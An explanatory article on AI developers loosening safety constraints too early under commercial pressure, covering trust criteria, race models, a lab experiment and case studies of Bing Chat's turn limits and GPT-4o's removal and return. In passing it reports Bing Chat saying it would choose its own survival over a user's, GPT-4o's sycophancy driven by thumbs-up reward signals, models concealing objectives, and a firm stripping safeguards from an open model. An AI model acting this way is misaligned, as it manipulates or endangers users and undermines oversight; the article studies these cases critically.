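# Premature relaxation of AI safety constraints under commercial and competitive pressure

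## What it means to loosen an AI constraint too early

AI developers limit what their systems may do. A chatbot declines to explain how to grow a pathogen, and a coding assistant asks before it deletes a file. Developers expect to loosen many of these limits once there is evidence that the system can be trusted without them. Premature relaxation means loosening such a limit before that evidence exists. The pressure to do so is mostly commercial. Customers want systems that do more on their own, competitors sell products with fewer limits, and users complain about the limits they run into.

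Much of the public record concerns Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both have published rules for their own conduct and sell to the public, so outsiders can compare what they promised with what they later did.

### The vocabulary

A *constraint* is any limit that a developer places on an AI system's outputs, actions, users or further development. Parents set a similar limit when they forbid a newly licensed teenager to drive after dark. A *relaxation* is a change that lets the system do more, or lets it do the same things with less checking. The parents relax their limits when they allow night driving. They also relax them when they stop asking for a message on arrival, even if the teenager drives only where she drove before.

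The *trust criterion* is the evidence that should exist before a constraint is loosened. For the parents, it might be twenty hours of supervised night driving without a serious mistake. *Recalibration* means changing a constraint because new evidence shows it was too tight or too loose. If the parents banned the motorway and then learn from accident figures that the back road is more dangerous, they recalibrate by allowing the motorway and banning the back road. A *rollback* withdraws something already granted, as when the parents take back the keys after a crash.

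A developer loosens a constraint too early if it does so before the evidence meets the trust criterion, or after weakening that criterion without new evidence.

Unlike a young driver, an AI agent may be replaced or altered soon after it passes a test. Agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using tools such as a browser or a command line. A developer may replace the underlying model within months, and some agents go on learning while in use, so a single pass is not enough. Organisations can also leave a good deal to a human employee's discretion because professional norms, reputation and the fear of penalties restrain the employee, but an agent has none of these by nature. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) concludes from this that an agent's authority should stay justified by current evidence.

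### Four kinds of constraint

The most familiar constraints govern what a model says. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, and Anthropic has written a long document, *Claude's Constitution*, describing how Claude should behave. But training is unreliable, and *Claude's Constitution* warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match its ideals. Developers therefore add classifiers, smaller automated systems that flag or block risky requests and outputs. Loosening such a constraint can mean retraining the model or just changing a setting on the classifier.

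Other constraints govern what a system does without approval. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a person must explicitly approve high-risk or low-confidence actions, while lower-risk ones go ahead with less supervision. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades agents on a five-level scale and proposes "autonomy certificates" that risk assessors could consult. Relaxing this kind of constraint may leave the model and its abilities unchanged while letting the agent act without asking for permission.

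A developer can also restrict who may use a system. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a broad release of its Astra model but at first limited the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The clearest case of developers lifting a user restriction involves military customers. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded review of nine companies by a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risk, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military applications and gradually reversed that policy between 2024 and 2026.

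Finally, some constraints govern whether development continues. Several companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies that state which safeguards each dangerous capability requires. A framework may commit the company to stop training a model, or to withhold it, if the model reaches a given level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, before the safeguards are in place. This constraint applies to the developer rather than the product, and only the developer's own management enforces it unless a law requires it.

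The four kinds of constraint can substitute for one another. In its Astra announcement, OpenAI widened access to the model but narrowed access to its most dangerous skills, so judging the decision by either change alone would be misleading.

### What makes a loosening premature

The simplest case is a stated criterion that the evidence does not meet. For that, someone has to have stated one, and *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) shows what a precise statement looks like. Write Λ for an agent's level of autonomy, S(Λ) for the set of test scenarios it must face at that level, and θ(Λ) for the pass mark. The paper requires that

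Λⱼ > Λᵢ ⟹ |S(Λⱼ)| > |S(Λᵢ)| and θ(Λⱼ) > θ(Λᵢ).

The rule requires an AI to pass more tests, with a higher score, before it gets more autonomy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shop's refund agent must handle 90 percent of 200 scenarios correctly before it can draft refunds for a clerk to approve, and 99 percent of 1,000 before it can issue refunds itself. If it scores 96 percent on the larger set and the shop lets it issue refunds anyway, the relaxation is premature, and anyone with the test results can see that. The paper acknowledges that the number of scenarios and the pass mark are engineering choices, which the theory does not supply. A shop could set its pass marks at 50 and 51 percent and still comply. Meeting a criterion therefore shows that a loosening was not premature by the developer's own standard, but not that the standard was good.

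More often, outsiders have no criterion to check. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index of 30 AI agents. Developers had published agent-specific safety documents for only four of them. They had disclosed no internal safety results for 25 and no data from third-party tests for 23. The companies may have run tests they didn't publish, but without the results, outsiders can't tell whether an agent was given its permissions because testing supported the decision or because a launch date had arrived.

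General formulas do little to establish how much evidence of reliability is enough. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) recommends reducing human interventions gradually as a system demonstrates reliability, with periodic spot checks even afterwards. This is sound general advice, but a developer still has to decide how many tasks, of what difficulty and with how many errors, count as a demonstration. Without that decision, it can treat any month without a scandal as sufficient evidence. The criterion should scale with the potential harm, so a stated reason is enough to let a chatbot swear but not to loosen constraints on an agent with access to a company's payments. Requiring a written pass mark for every change would arguably make nearly every product update premature, since few companies set one for changes as minor as allowing swearing.

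A developer may also rewrite a criterion to fit the decision. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers used the phrase "moving goalpost" to describe how four leading companies had weakened or voided their pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) fairly cautions that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Rewriting a criterion is not wrong in itself, since the first version may be badly made. But the reason for the change should bear on whether the model is safe, as a finding that a test measured the wrong thing does and a rival's lead does not.

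The temptation to rewrite the criteria may grow, because some of them are getting harder to check. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering, in which the company told investors that its models had become better at concealing their objectives or behaviours, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". If a company has promised to wait for a measurement that is becoming harder to make, it can wait indefinitely or change the promise.

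### Why the outcome does not settle the matter

A clean record after a constraint is loosened is weak evidence that the decision was justified. Suppose an agent ruins one task in 10,000, and its developer stops requiring human approval without having tested the agent. The chance that the next 1,000 tasks all go well is (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 percent. The developer will probably see no failures and conclude that the decision was right, even though it had no grounds for the decision and has learned very little since. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 consecutive tasks without a failure, and those tasks would have to resemble future ones.

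Suppose another developer tests thoroughly, establishes a failure rate of one in 100,000, judges that rate acceptable for the work, and only then removes the approval step. Over a million tasks it should expect about ten failures. The first may make the news, but it will not show that the developer loosened the constraint too early. A hundred failures would show that the tests had missed something and that the constraint needed recalibrating. Such outcomes are evidence about what to do next, but whether the earlier decision was premature depends on what the developer knew, and had promised to know, when it made that decision.

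Loosening a constraint first and watching the results has another drawback, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) explains through the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can still steer it but do not know its effects. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is difficult and expensive. A developer that relies on rollback to correct its mistakes is counting on discovering them before its customers have rebuilt their work around the new permission.

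### Three pressures and how they reach a decision

Companies buy AI agents to save labour, and each request for approval takes up staff time, so an agent that asks less often is worth more to them. Developers have the same incentive when they use their own models. Anthropic's prospectus, as Nolan reports, describes models that write a large and growing share of the company's code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, notes a related warning in the same filing that the pace of autonomous work alone could exceed what human reviewers can monitor. Cutting checks looks efficient when they are the slowest step in the work.

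Rivals' looser products put pressure on a company by threatening its market share. Grey and Segerie describe how one company trims its safety testing to release sooner, which improves its expected position and worsens everybody else's. The others trim theirs to keep up, and all of them end up with less safety work than they would have preferred, in roughly the same competitive order as before. Some products are sold specifically for having fewer safeguards. Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, profiles Abliteration, a Palo Alto start-up that strips many of the safeguards from a Chinese open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) and sells the result as AI that "doesn't say no". Competition also loosens limits on what customers may do with a model. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models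 for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Defense Department cut its use of Claude. Within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. OpenAI said that it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but companies can still see from this that refusing such uses may lose them a contract to a competitor.

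Drug companies compete fiercely but seldom race to cut safety testing, so competition alone does not explain the pattern. Grey and Segerie attribute this restraint to regulators who can reject a drug, courts that can award heavy damages, and doctors and patients who prefer proven medicines. Buyers of AI struggle to judge how safe a product is, but they can immediately see how often it refuses.

Complaints about restrictions first take up staff time, because someone has to answer them and adjust the safeguards, and they threaten revenue if unhappy customers leave. They can lead to changes quickly. Axios reported in its article on the two companies' share offerings that the September 2026 versions of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models responded to criticism of the initial release over cost, data sharing and a tendency to refuse legitimate requests.

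Investors can amplify all of these. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Before the offering, Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases or limit what the company earns from its most capable models. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* imagined a quarterly call in which analysts judge Anthropic slow and too safe after OpenAI ships a stronger chatbot first. The company's costs leave it little financial leeway. Mills reports that it has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing, with some commitments requiring minimum payments regardless of demand.

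Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out its legal duty, as a public benefit corporation, to balance stockholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against a stated public purpose. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), experts say this arrangement leaves the company wide leeway in measuring whether it benefits society, and Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. These are forecasts about a newly listed company. They identify a way shareholder pressure could loosen safety constraints, but no one has yet traced a particular loosening to Anthropic's public shareholders.

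### Why loosening is often right

Not every constraint is worth keeping. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) cites a long-standing finding from automation research that people can go wrong by trusting a machine too little as well as too much. An unnecessary refusal leaves a nurse without dosage information or a security engineer without a test, and an unnecessary approval step takes up a person's attention with a decision the machine may make better. In a passage quoted by The Decoder, Anthropic's constitution criticises "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability", though it also says humans must remain able to correct current models.

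Safeguards against rare dangers are especially prone to false positives. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a classifier catches 95 percent of the dangerous requests while wrongly blocking 1 percent of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99 of every 100 blocked requests are harmless. The developer often doesn't know why the blocked users wanted an answer, though the users do. OpenAI warned in advance that Astra's safeguards might flag legitimate work and slow, pause or stop users' tasks.

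Complaints can point to real mistakes, and a company can correct them without giving up the constraint. In June 2026, Anthropic faced a backlash for giving some Fable 5 users weaker answers without telling them. Fortune (2026) reported that the company dropped the secrecy but kept downgrading some requests, partly to enforce its ban on using the model to build competing AI systems.

User complaints are lopsided evidence about a safeguard, because people who are wrongly blocked have good reason to complain, while people who get a dangerous answer have good reason to keep quiet. A developer that listens only to its users will hear about false positives and almost never about misses, the harmful requests that a safeguard lets through. It can reduce complaints by building a more accurate classifier, which lowers both kinds of error, or by making the existing one less sensitive, which reduces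 false positives but lets more harmful requests through. Users will notice the same improvement either way. Anthropic promised 85 percent fewer interventions on medical and biology questions for its new Claude models of September 2026, but that figure is consistent with either method, and telling them apart requires knowing the rate of misses as well.

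## Race models and an experiment on competition and risk-taking

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the race to cut safety work mathematically. The model is far simpler than the AI industry, but it shows which assumptions produce the race.

### The Armstrong model

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and each chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losing teams' precautions make no difference, because those teams never finish their AI.

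A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have μ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose full safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team then lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01, and because a win is worth almost 1, it gains about 0.01. The lower safety hurts it only when it wins, which happens half the time, so it loses about 0.005. The team comes out ahead, and its rival has the same incentive. Both keep cutting safety until s = 0.5, where a win is worth only half as much and the gain from a further cut equals the loss. Each team still wins half the time, but half of all races now end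 in disaster, and each team's expected payoff has fallen to 0.25.

Neither team has learned anything new about the technology's dangers along the way, so this is premature relaxation in its purest form.

When n teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if that is negative. In the example above, a third team raises the chance from 50 to 67 percent, and five teams raise it to 80 percent. A team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins. With five teams, each wins one race in five, so its carelessness does it less harm on average, while a given cut in safety improves its chances of winning by as much as before.

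Knowledge can also raise the danger. The table applies the model's formulas to teams with e = 1 and μ = 2. At this value of μ, capability varies more widely between teams, so skill matters more and corner-cutting less.

| Teams | Chance of disaster if teams know nobody's capability | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
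| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions because it is unlikely to win otherwise. When every team's capability is public, the leader chooses its safety level based on its lead over the next team. With a lead of 1, it can maintain full safety, but with a lead of 0.1, it drops to a safety level of 0.1 to stay ahead.

Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions to both results. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams can lower the danger, because only weak teams take risks and the winner among many teams is seldom weak. If enmity is mild and skill matters little, teams that know one another's capability may be safer than teams that know only their own.

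### What changes when rivals can respond

Later models support the result about the number of competitors more firmly than the result about knowledge. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources from safety to speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also finds that each laboratory races harder as the number of laboratories grows. In Gan's main scenario, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, and a common speed rule would extend this to 69 months. The 18-month figure is an assumption that Gan took from a forecasting group's scenario, adjusting the strength of competition until the model reproduced it.

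Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets luck affect the outcome. In this model, rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart and cut their precautions sharply when they learn that they are close. Public knowledge of where each rival stood was more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead nearly decided the race.

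The teams in these two models also choose once and cannot react, whereas companies can see a rival slow down and do the same. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance until they decide to stop. When the risk is high relative to the profit from going further, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said roughly this of themselves in January 2026. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, but if they find out too slowly, racing until disaster can become self-sustaining. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds the possibility that firms hide their capabilities. The longer a firm can conceal its progress, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the harder it is for either to hold back. Learning that a rival is close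 behind may therefore be dangerous, while learning that it has slowed down may help.

The models differ on how much one careful company can achieve alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect competitors to slow down when one firm convincingly commits to caution, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of them work. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partially, and one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds them all.

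### Paid participants in a simulated race

All of these models assume that competitors calculate their best move. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) instead observed how people behaved in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to play a company in a technological race. Their main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions.

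In every round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe, which moved them 1 step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5. Unsafe also paid more. If the rival chose Safe, a player earned 2.4 units of experimental currency by choosing Unsafe and 1 by choosing Safe. If the rival chose Unsafe, the player earned 2 by choosing Unsafe and 0.6 by choosing Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

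Each Unsafe choice increased a player's private risk of a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback.

A player under the 60 percent cap who chooses Unsafe in six of nine rounds advances 6 × 1.5 + 3 × 1 = 12 steps, and her risk is 0.6 × 6/9, or 40 percent. She beats a rival who chose Unsafe four times and advanced 11 steps, but then has a 40 percent chance of losing everything. Under the 90 percent cap, the same choices would carry a risk of 60 percent. Against a rival who always played Safe, she could have won under the 60 percent cap by 9.5 steps to 9 with a single Unsafe choice, at a risk of less than 7 percent.

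The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting data. They expected players to choose Safe more often under the 90 percent cap than under the 60 percent cap. They also expected a player's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time under both caps, and their choices among the gambles did not significantly predict their behaviour.

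Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group after seeing how the others had played. Its members chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, significantly more often in a simple comparison. But the groups played in different months, and people from South Africa made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group and 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The difference was not significant in regressions that accounted for nationality, sex, age and risk preference.

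### Copying a rival and falling behind

The paper's main findings come from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns they did not predict. Such patterns need a new experiment to confirm them.

Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. The coefficient of 0.607 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.8, so a player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would choose it about 65 percent of the time after their opponent did. This estimate applies to players whose own last choice was Safe and whose position in the race was average.

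The coefficient falls to 0.28 (an odds ratio of about 1.3) and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance in the type of regression the researchers had preregistered, which gives each pair its own baseline. Some of the apparent copying may therefore arise because some pairs were more reckless than others throughout.

The effect of falling behind depended on what the player had just done. Combining the coefficients gives the change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each step that a player trails:

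| Player's last choice | Rival's last choice | Change in odds of Unsafe per step behind |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | +34% |
| Safe | Unsafe | +8% |
| Unsafe | Safe | −16% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −19% |

Trailing was associated with more Unsafe play among people who had just played Safe, and with less among people who had just played Unsafe. The evidence for this difference between the two groups (p = 0.011) is stronger than the evidence for the 34 percent figure, which is only just significant (p = 0.048) and loses significance if the analysis excludes each player's first-round choice (p = 0.113). These results do not support the broader claim that falling behind drives unsafe development.

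### From players to companies

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much competition increased Unsafe play. People might have chosen Unsafe nearly as often if they had played alone, since it paid more in each round. A comparison group without a rival would have helped settle this.

The participants also played for a £2 prize, saw their exact risk on the screen, and had two minutes for each decision. An AI company stands to gain or lose billions, does not know its risk, and decides through managers, lawyers and safety staff who may disagree. These differences could make a company either more careful or less careful. The setback in the experiment affected only the player who had taken the risk, whereas in the Armstrong model a disaster ruins everyone.

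The finding that players copied one another is the one most worth checking in companies, because AI developers can see one another's releases much as the players saw one another's choices. Unlike companies, though, the players could not lose customers or be sued.

### When competition rewards safety

Competition can make carelessness more expensive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that extra testing costs a company £10 million and lowers the chance of a serious failure from 5 percent to 1 percent. The testing pays for itself if a failure would cost the company more than £250 million. A monopolist might lose only £100 million, because its customers have nowhere else to go. A company with close competitors might lose £400 million as customers leave, so it has good reason to test. Court-awarded damages would raise the cost of failure for either company.

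Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) set out this case in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written while they worked at OpenAI, and gave reasons it may be weaker for AI. Buyers have trouble judging safety, and the harm often falls on outsiders and may never affect the company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of fake intimate images. The person whose face appears in them usually isn't a customer of the company whose model made them. Liability law can make the company pay for such harm even if its reputation doesn't suffer.

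Askell and colleagues also questioned how much being first is worth. A company that enters a market later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and AI development may have no end point. If being first is worth less, a company gains less by cutting its precautions.

Economists disagree about whether more competitors strengthen the incentive to be careful. In a theoretical model, Chen and Hua (2017) found that a firm gains less from a good reputation when it has more competitors. But Chen, Su and colleagues found evidence that competition may reduce misconduct in *Do product market threats discipline corporate misconduct?*, a study of 8,427 American firms between 2000 and 2018. Firms facing the strongest competitive threats had a recorded violation in 7.4 percent of years, compared with 17 percent for firms facing the weakest. The link remained after the researchers accounted for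 size, profitability and industry, and violations also fell in industries after large tariff cuts exposed them to foreign competition. The researchers are still cautious about calling competition the cause.

This is better evidence about corporate behaviour than a game with a £2 prize, but it concerns breaches of existing law. The most common were breaches of workplace safety rules, which government agencies enforce, publishing the violations they find. Many limits on AI systems are the developer's own policy, so a company that loosens one may break no law and a regulator may have no violation to record. Competition also makes a company lose business over a failure only if its customers can move to a surviving rival. They can when one company's coding agent deletes a client's files, but not in the disaster that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, which leaves every team with nothing.

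## How Bing Chat and GPT-4o changed after user complaints

Many users complained in 2023 after Microsoft limited the length of conversations with Bing Chat, and in 2025 after OpenAI removed GPT-4o, a popular model, from ChatGPT. Both companies relented within days. They explained most of their decisions publicly, so outsiders can compare each change with the evidence the company offered for it.

### Bing Chat's hostile conversations

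On 7 February 2023, Microsoft opened a preview of Bing Chat, a chatbot in its Bing search engine that ran on an OpenAI model. Within days, testers were publishing conversations in which the chatbot became hostile or strange. It insisted to one user that the year was 2022 and called him rude for disagreeing. It told a student who had published its confidential instructions that it would probably choose its own survival over his. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose of the New York Times, it told him that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

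Much of the trouble with Bing Chat arose in long conversations. A language model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, so a hostile exchange becomes part of the input for the next reply. Microsoft wrote on 15 February that Bing could become repetitive or be provoked into an unintended tone in sessions of 15 or more questions. According to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023), Microsoft had not tested such sessions internally and described the public preview as a way to find unusual uses.

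On 17 February Microsoft capped each conversation at 5 turns and each user at 50 turns a day, with a turn being one question and its reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier exchanges from the model's context. The cap was blunt, but it worked without detecting hostile replies or retraining the model.

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* supported the cap by reporting that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1 percent of conversations ran to 50 messages or more. These figures suggest that the cap would inconvenience few people. They don't measure how often Bing became hostile after 5, 10 or 20 turns, which Microsoft needed to know before raising the cap.

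### How Microsoft raised the limits

The cap lasted four days in its original form. The main increases were:

| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day | Grounds Microsoft gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 February | 6 | 60 | Enough for most people's daily use |
| 24 February | 6, at times 8 | 100 | Already announced as the next step |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 | "Steady progress" on quality |
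| Late March | 20 | 200 | A weekend trial that seemed to go well |
| About 31 May | 30 | 300 | None reported |

Endicott reported in *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* that the original cap had caused a backlash on social media. Microsoft presented the first increase as the start of a return to longer chats. It again cited usage data, which showed how much people wanted to talk to Bing but not how Bing behaved in those chats.

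When Microsoft raised Bing Chat's turn limits on 8 March, its marketing chief, Yusuf Mehdi, wrote that engineering progress had given the company "confidence to expand the testing", according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft is slowly lifting Bing Chat's restrictive turn limits* (2023). Mehdi gave no measurements. The day before, another executive, Mikhail Parakhin, had explained that a fault had lowered the limit per conversation from the intended eight turns to six.

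The late-March increase had the best support. Microsoft's Michael Schechter said the company had tried the new limits over a weekend and everything looked to be working well, Tech Newsday reported. Such a trial can reveal a serious problem, but Microsoft did not say how many long conversations it had covered or what would have counted as a failure. The new limit of 20 turns also exceeded the 15 questions at which Microsoft had warned of trouble six weeks earlier. When the limit rose to 30, Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Chat Increased Limits, Added More Travel Visuals* (2023) reported the new numbers but no safety evidence for them.

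In the first week, Microsoft doubled the daily allowance but raised the limit on each conversation by only one turn. The conversation limit mattered more because the trouble came from long conversations, and a user who started ten short ones in a day posed little risk.

Other constraints changed at the same time. Microsoft steered Bing away from certain questions, and in late February the chatbot often ended a conversation when a user asked about its feelings or its rules. Around the start of March, Microsoft added a choice of three tones: Precise for short, search-focused answers, Creative for longer ones, and Balanced in between. The same update changed behaviours that had "unnecessarily constrained responses" or made them seem defensive. If Bing behaved well at 10 turns, the cause might therefore be the new tone settings, the questions it would no longer answer, or improvements in the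 model, and Microsoft published nothing that would distinguish their effects.

The complaints were valid because the five-turn cap left little room for work that needs repeated correction, such as writing code or formatting text. A weekend trial followed by a modest increase was also reasonable given the risk. An insulting search assistant does limited harm in most cases, and Microsoft could have reversed each increase overnight. But Microsoft never stated its criteria for trusting the chatbot with longer conversations, so nobody outside the company could tell what result would have made it stop raising the cap. Microsoft renamed Bing Chat Copilot in November 2023 and still offers it under that name.

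### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and made it ChatGPT's main model for more than a year. An update on 25 April 2025 caused the model to flatter its users, a fault researchers call sycophancy. People posted replies in which it praised absurd business plans and applauded a user who said they had stopped taking medication. On 28 April, OpenAI began to withdraw the update.

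Developers train a chatbot partly by scoring its replies and adjusting the model towards those that score well. OpenAI explained on 2 May that it had added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to approve of replies that agree with them, and the company concluded that the new score had weakened the one that had limited flattery. Users' preferences had loosened the constraint through the training process, without any complaints or a manager's decision to permit more flattery.

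OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The results of its standard tests were good, and in an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and others the old, people seemed to like the new one. A few expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, so the company relied on the positive results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

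The update had met a criterion that measured popularity. An A/B test is especially poor at catching flattery because flattery raises the score. OpenAI could withdraw the update quickly because it still had the previous version, and there was little protest because few people had grown attached to the new one after three days.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day, without notice. Some users complained that the new model gave short, flat answers or disrupted their workflows. Others wrote as if they had lost a friend. On 8 August, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying users, and by 12 August all of them could choose it again.

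GPT-4o's return exposed those users to a model with weaker safeguards. On prompts that OpenAI had designed to draw out flattery, GPT-4o gave sycophantic replies 14.5 percent of the time, against less than 6 percent for GPT-5. GPT-4o also had a known weakness on self-harm. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed in the law firm's suit against OpenAI, cites results that OpenAI published with GPT-5. GPT-4o had scored 100 percent on avoiding self-harm instructions in tests of single questions, but 73.5 percent in tests of whole conversations. The conversations may also have been harder in other ways, so their length may not explain the whole drop.

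However, OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to replace a confusing menu of models with a single system, not as a safety measure. Its reversal loosened nothing compared with 6 August, since it restored the access paying users had then and did not bring back the flattering version of April. But it did give them a more sycophantic model than they had on 8 August, and OpenAI's only new information about that model was that people missed it.

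On balance, OpenAI restored a product people liked despite a safety problem it had already measured. The company could have given GPT-5 the older model's warmth or longer answers without the flattery, but that would have taken more than a few days. The people most eager to have GPT-4o back included those most attached to it, for whom constant agreement may be most harmful. On 10 August, Altman acknowledged that some users were unusually attached to particular models, and wrote that OpenAI did not want its AI to reinforce the delusions of people in a fragile state.

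### Stricter models for sensitive conversations

OpenAI soon limited when the restored model would answer. On 2 September 2025, it announced that a router, software that chooses which model answers, would send conversations showing signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Reasoning models work through a problem before replying, and OpenAI had found that they followed safety instructions more consistently.

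When OpenAI began testing the router later that month, GPT-4o users noticed that some replies came from another model and complained that the company was overriding their choice. OpenAI kept the router, but said that it switched models for one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. People could still use GPT-4o for ordinary conversation, but another model replied when the router recognised a situation where GPT-4o's tendency to agree was most dangerous.

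On 14 October Altman announced that OpenAI would relax ChatGPT's restrictions "in most cases". He wrote that the company had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health, which had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. According to Altman, OpenAI could now relax the restrictions safely because it had mitigated the serious problems and had new tools. He added that verified adults would be able to generate erotica from December.

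Altman had in effect made the general relaxation depend on progress on mental health, and the erotica on working age checks. OpenAI published evidence on mental health on 27 October, 13 days after his announcement. On a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 91 percent of the time, up from 77 percent for the previous version. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15 percent of users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, which is 1.2 million of its about 800 million weekly users.

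The improvement was large, and OpenAI may have known the results before Altman wrote. But the model still fails in 9 percent of hard cases, so the problem is not solved, even if OpenAI chose those cases for their difficulty and the failure rate in ordinary use is much lower. Altman did not say what failure rate would have been too high to go ahead.

### The planned adult mode

The erotica feature, which became known as adult mode, required OpenAI to tell adults from children. In January 2026, OpenAI began to roll out software that estimates a user's age, and adults it mistook for minors complained, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Puts ChatGPT 'Adult Mode' on Hold Indefinitely*. They could correct the error by verifying their age with an outside company, Persona.

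Age-estimation software makes the same two kinds of error as a classifier. In an invented example, a service has 90 million adult users and 10 million minors, and its software misjudges 2 percent of the adults and 5 percent of the minors. It shuts 1.8 million adults out of adult mode and lets 500,000 minors in. Here too, most complaints will come from the adults wrongly shut out.

OpenAI's advisers also warned about unhealthy emotional attachment, according to OECD's *OpenAI Faces Backlash Over ChatGPT 'Adult Mode'* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents. The entry records the concern that failed age checks could expose millions of minors to explicit material. Age checks and parental controls would not protect an adult who came to depend on a chatbot as a sexual partner.

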